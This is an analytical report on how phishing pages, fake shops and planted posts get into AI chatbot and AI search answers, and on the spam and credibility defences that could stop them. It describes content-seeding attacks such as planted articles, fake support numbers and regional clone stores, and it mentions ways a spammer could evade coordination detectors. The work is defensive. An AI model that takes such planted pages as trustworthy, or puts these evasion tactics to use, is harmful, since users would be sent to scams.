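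Netcraft made a more specific claim in 2025, after Perplexity recommended a fake Wells Fargo page. KnowBe4's *AI-Generated Summaries Mistakenly Suggest Phishing Sites* quotes the company as saying that the page reached Perplexity's answer by "bypassing traditional signals like domain authority or reputation". If so, the scammer did not need to build links to the page. Data on the page's incoming links and its position in ordinary search results would help to confirm this, but the quoted explanation includes neither.

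Netcraft also found about 17,000 phishing pages on GitBook, a service that hosts technical documentation, aimed at cryptocurrency users. TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI tools could be putting users at risk* reports that the attackers had optimised the pages for language models instead of for Google. These scammers didn't need links of their own either, because they could rely on GitBook's reputation. The 17,000 figure counts published pages, so it doesn't show how many appeared in AI answers.

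### Small brands and regional questions

In Podqi's test, 16% of answers to questions about regional sites and international shipping included risky addresses, compared with about 9% of answers to all questions. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones.

Thousands of sites link to a large brand's official site, and newspapers, retailers and customers often mention its address. A model may have learned the address in training, and a search will return many pages that confirm it. A small brand may have only its own site and a few reviews, so a clone with a well-chosen name has much less competition. Netcraft adds that small brands appear less often in training data, which makes a model more likely to invent an address for them. An attacker can then register the invented address.

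Regional questions can cause the same problem for a large brand. A shopper in Manchester might ask for the British site of a company that sells only from the United States. No such site exists, but companies rarely publish a page saying so. A scammer's page titled with the brand's name and "UK official store" may be the only one that matches the question. Antipov reports that chatbots sometimes named regional shops for brands that had none. Several of the clones that Ask Silver found had "UK" or "London" in their addresses, which would match such a question.

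Link scores would help with only one of these problems. If a small brand has a genuine site, even a few links from established shops or magazines would distinguish it from a new clone with none. If the regional site doesn't exist, there is no genuine page to rank above the fake, so the system would have to reject every result.

A reporter for Tom's Guide who learned to spot fake stores "the hard way" recommends a similar check by hand. Warning signs include a shop that claims to be long established but has almost no presence outside its own website, or one that seems to come up only in an AI assistant's answers.

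### The missing comparison with ordinary search

Netcraft doesn't report testing ordinary search with the same questions, and the accounts of Podqi's test don't mention such a comparison. Ask Silver and Dark Sourcery showed that fake sites and numbers can reach AI answers, but didn't measure how often this happens in AI or ordinary search. These cases therefore can't show that AI search is weaker than ordinary search.

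Netcraft's figures show why the comparison matters. Suppose each result in an ordinary search had the same 0.28% chance of being malicious, independently of the others. The chance that a page of ten results contained at least one malicious link would be

1 − 0.9972¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%

That is higher than the 1.7% Netcraft found for AI answers. The real rate for ordinary search could be far lower or higher, and without knowing it, we can't tell whether 1.7% is a good or bad result.

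Chatbots could be either more or less likely than search engines to direct people to scams. Rob Duncan of Netcraft argues in Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) that large brands have spent decades getting their own domains to the top of search results, and that this work doesn't carry over to chatbots. But ordinary search also fails on small brands. McCarty Carino (2026), a reporter for the radio programme Marketplace, came across a probable fake shop after searching Google for Davines, an Italian hair-care brand.

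Of the three chatbots Podqi ranked, Gemini returned the fewest risky sites. It is also the one for which Chen and Koudas found the strongest association between links and citations. A preference for well-linked pages could explain the low rate, since it would keep out many new clones. But the three services differ in many other ways, including which index they use and how they filter unsafe sites, so the low rate may have nothing to do with links.

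A useful test would put the same questions to chatbots and search engines on the same day, count the same kinds of site, and record where each site appeared. It should also enter the chatbots' rewritten queries into the search engines, to show whether a fake shop appeared because of the ranking or the rewritten query. Even if chatbots and search engines showed fake shops equally often, the harm could differ, because a search engine lists a fake shop among other results, whereas Perplexity told its user that the goods were genuine.

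## Whether search engines' spam defences protect AI answers

A search engine's spam defences protect an AI answer only if they act before the AI service receives the pages. If Google removes a fake shop from its index, AI Overviews can't cite the shop, because they only use pages from that index. ChatGPT could still find it through Bing or OpenAI's own index.

An AI system can therefore have link scores or spam defences without having both. Developers who train on Common Crawl get pages that harmonic centrality, a link-based score, helped to select, but with much weaker spam protection than Google's. Gemini may be in the opposite position, because FastSearch picks from pages that Google has already screened for spam, but it may not use links to rank them.

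### Where Google acts against spam

Google's first defence is to keep spam out of its index. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Google scores the pages it crawls and tries to exclude those with no value to users, such as spam-heavy ones. Spam and quality scores also affect how often Google crawls a page. A link farm may raise its target's quality score, which would bring the crawler back sooner, but a bad spam score would keep the crawler away. The court didn't say which effect is stronger.

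Google can also lower a page's ranking. It uses automated systems and human reviewers to enforce its rules against bought links, repurposed expired domains and content that exploits a host's reputation. The reviewers can impose a penalty called a manual action.

Lowering a page's ranking does little in a data void. If only one page matches a query, it comes first even after a penalty, so Google would have to remove it from its results.

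The rules also don't prevent all content seeding. Google accepts paid links if the site marks them so that they don't pass on ranking credit. This protects the link score, but a model can still read and repeat the article around the link. Google's site reputation policy, which bars exploiting a host's standing, exempts forums, comment sections and press-release services, the kinds of site where planting text is easiest. A separate rule covers spam that users post, but Google can enforce it only when it recognises the post as spam.

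Under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions against rented pages have not affected search results in the European Economic Area (EEA) since August 30. Euronext reports that publishers had complained about the penalty and that EU regulators said it demoted news sites carrying content from commercial partners. A separate ranking for the rented section may replace the penalty, but it isn't automatic, and the section doesn't immediately lose the benefit of its host's reputation. ITIF's *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) blames the change on the Digital Markets Act, the EU law behind the regulators' investigation.

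### Which defences reach which product

The table shows how far Google's defences probably extend, based on what is known about each product's search results.

| Defence | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Gemini app | ChatGPT, when it uses scraped Google results | An AI company's own index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping spam out of Google's index | Yes | Probably | Yes | No, the company needs its own filter |
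| Discounting bought links | Yes, if they use the core ranking as Google says | Undisclosed | Yes | Undisclosed |
| Manual actions against rented pages | Only outside the EEA | Undisclosed | Depends on where the search appears to come from | Undisclosed |

If a service scrapes Google from a server in Frankfurt, it may receive rented pages that Google would demote for a searcher in the United States. An AI service that uses those results could then show the pages to American users. Nobody appears to have tested this.

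Copilot gets whatever protection Bing's ranking provides. That protection failed against some of the links Van Goethem and colleagues bought, although their test is now old.

Using several search providers can weaken a defence. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that ChatGPT uses its own index along with Bing and licensed data providers, according to PPC Land. Suppose a service combines results from three indexes, each of which lets through 10% of spam pages. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one index let a particular page through would be

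1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

Spam filters probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower. The service could also filter the combined results itself.

AI companies may be able to get some of Google's spam scores. A court ordered Google to give qualified competitors a copy of certain index data, including each page's address, spam score and the date Google first found it. Gabriel Weinberg of the search engine DuckDuckGo testified that the scores would "immediately be used to plug holes". But each competitor gets only one copy, which won't include scores for pages published later. If a spammer buys an expired domain after the copy is made, the copy will still show the scores of the previous owner's pages.

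### What the companies have said and changed

On May 15, 2026, Google added attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search to its definition of spam. PPC Land (2026) reports that this added no new rules for website owners, and eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* says Google called it a clarification of rules it already enforced. The change followed Thomas Germain's hot-dog experiment and makes clear that a page like his can count as spam even if nobody bought links to it.

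The same policies prohibit impersonating a business or pretending to offer its customer support. The fake phone numbers in the Dark Sourcery campaign therefore appear to break Google's spam rules, even though Google said they fell outside its vulnerability reporting programme.

The policies apply to Google Search, and the new wording doesn't mention the Gemini app. A Google spokesman said AI features in Search rely on the core ranking systems, while Gemini uses "filtering and other quality-assurance methods". This fits the evidence that Gemini uses FastSearch instead of the full ranking, but it doesn't show which spam filters Search and Gemini share.

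OpenAI says it takes steps to detect and disrupt sources that have low credibility or that it suspects of covert influence. It may also have changed how ChatGPT searches. *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale* (Willison, 2026) describes data from Promptwatch, a company that tracks chatbot answers for marketers. For weeks, only 0.3% to 0.5% of ChatGPT's search queries in that data were restricted to a named website, but on August 8 the share jumped to 16–17%. Ten days later, Promptwatch reported that ChatGPT had become much less likely to use Reddit in those searches.

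A contributor to Search Engine Journal thinks OpenAI restricts some searches to a few trusted sites partly to reduce spam. That is plausible, because such a search can't return a spammer's new domain, but OpenAI had announced only that it was making answers more reliable and focused. About five in six of the queries in Promptwatch's figures still had no such restriction, and those figures cover only the prompts it tracks.

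When a model restricts its search to sites it names in advance, small, unfamiliar sites cannot appear, however good their pages are. Spammers can still reach these searches by publishing on one of the named sites.

The evidence of an earlier change is weaker. Seer Interactive found that ChatGPT's citations of listicles fell by 30% between December 2025 and January 2026. Companies often publish them to rank themselves first, as Germain did. OpenAI may have started to demote listicles, but a change of model or search provider could also explain a one-month drop.

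Microsoft's response to NPR's propaganda test was narrower. It removed Bing's AI summaries for the reported queries, which doesn't necessarily protect someone who words the question differently. Six services, including Perplexity, ChatGPT and Google AI, acknowledged the Fudan team's warning about planted articles. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, they said they would consider the findings in future product work, but this didn't commit them to any particular defence.

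### Removing suspicious links from the graph

*Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (Carragher, Williams and Carley, 2024) tested two ways to make link scores less useful to unreliable news sites. The study used 3,211 news sites that already had reliability ratings.

One method ignored all links from suspected link sellers. The researchers identified these by taking a random fifth of the unreliable news sites and looking for other sites that linked to at least two of them, with at least 100,000 links in total. They adapted this from their earlier paper, *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (2024). The other method gave less weight to links that a site repeats on many pages, for example in a sidebar.

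| Method | Predicted traffic to unreliable sites | Predicted traffic to reliable sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore links from suspected sellers | −35% | −11% |
| Give repeated links less weight | +1% | +7% |
| Both | −32% | −5% |

These are predictions from a simple statistical model of how traffic varies with links and site size, so they don't show what would happen in a real search engine.

The effect was much smaller when the researchers recalculated PageRank for 93.9 million domains in Common Crawl's graph. They first extended their list of suspected sellers with Anti-TrustRank, which reverses TrustRank by spreading distrust from known bad sites to the sites that link to them. Ignoring links from the extended list reduced PageRank by about 10% for unreliable news sites and 2% for reliable ones. An unreliable site that lost 10% would need to raise its remaining score by about 11% to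 recover, and links from a link farm that isn't on the list might be enough.

Some honest sites lost far more than 2%. The researchers had categories for about 3,200 of the better-linked domains that lost at least half their PageRank. These included 293 news and media sites, 172 law and government sites and 89 university sites, but only 14 gambling sites. Some of the news sites were unreliable, but others seemed to be legitimate local outlets. Link sellers may link to respectable sites as camouflage. If so, ignoring the sellers' links would lower those sites' scores too.

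Small sites could also suffer if spam defences ignored every link from blogging services. The ten domains with the highest Anti-TrustRank scores included Wikipedia and the blogging services blogspot.com and wordpress.com. Ignoring all links from such services would stop spammers from using free blogs to reach the centre of the graph, but it would also discard honest bloggers' links, which might be the only links to a new site.

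The researchers reduced the side effects by targeting only sites that linked heavily to both unreliable news and scam casinos. Of the 70 highest-scoring sites on this narrower list, 65 were link sellers. But ignoring their links lowered unreliable news sites' PageRank by only about 5%.

Carragher and colleagues couldn't test their methods in a working search engine, and they didn't study AI answers. The methods would help an AI service only if its search results depended on link scores. They wouldn't help in a data void, where a page can rank first without any links.

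### Predicting which sites are credible

In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to classify websites as credible or not, using Common Crawl's link graph, the text of the sites and changes over time. Their best model classified 85% of sites correctly, compared with 56% for earlier methods.

Phishing datasets supplied about 650,000 of that test's 662,575 labelled domains, and datasets about misinformation supplied fewer than 5,000. The 85% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would recognise a covert advertisement or a site posing as a local newspaper. In a separate test on 11,520 news sites, the average error in predicting experts' credibility scores fell from 0.162 to 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1.

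An 85% accurate filter could also exclude many honest sites. Suppose it checks a million new sites, 5% of them malicious, and is equally accurate for both kinds:

Malicious sites flagged: 50,000 × 85% = 42,500

Honest sites flagged: 950,000 × 15% = 142,500

About 77% of the flagged sites would be honest. An AI service could use the prediction as one signal among several instead of blocking every flagged site, but Kondrup and colleagues didn't test it in AI search.

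In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) point out that new sites are hard to assess because they have no reputation. Their method judges a site by its articles and needs no prior knowledge of the site. This could be fairer to new publishers, but a spammer could write articles to suit the method, just as they could for training-data filters.

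### Changing which pages an answer cites

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* suggests three defences that don't depend on link scores: limiting how much any one domain contributes to an answer, giving new user posts less weight, and looking for coordinated posting. The researchers didn't test or simulate any of them.

A limit on citations per domain would stop a spammer from filling an answer with posts from one site. It would do less against the vendor the researchers paid $14, which spread 13 posts over five sites. If an answer cited ten pages, with at most two from each domain, five sites could supply all ten. A single page can also be enough to mislead a user, for example if it contains a fake phone number.

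The limit could help small honest sites by leaving more room for them, but it would leave more room for spam too. It could also make answers to specialised questions worse if most of the good pages are on one site.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that citing a wider range of sources improves credibility, but their evidence is mixed. They found that AI services return more diverse domains than traditional search engines, yet Bing had the highest credibility scores in their audit. The services also differed in many other ways, so an experiment would have to vary the range of sources within a single service.

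Giving new user posts less weight would probably have reduced the Fudan team's success. If AI services had ignored such posts for 30 days, none of the original 27 articles could have appeared in answers, because the researchers deleted them after 11 days. But a spammer can leave a post online until the 30 days have passed. The rule would also hide honest posts when they are most useful, such as a customer's warning about a new scam or a resident's account of a flood. It would hurt a small organisation that publishes only on social media more than a newspaper with its own site.

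Coordinated posting leaves clearer traces. The $14 vendor's posts were closely timed and came from accounts that suddenly changed subject. A detector could look for that combination, and for nearly identical text on different sites. Carragher and colleagues suggest looking for sudden bursts of new links, but they haven't tested this either.

Honest publicity can look much like a spam campaign. A charity might post one announcement on five sites within minutes, and a new company might hire an agency that uses established accounts. But a careful spammer could spread the posts over several weeks and have a language model reword each one. Nobody has measured how often a detector would catch such a campaign or wrongly flag an honest one. The evidence is divided between companies, because the publishing sites hold the account histories while the AI companies know which posts their answers cite.
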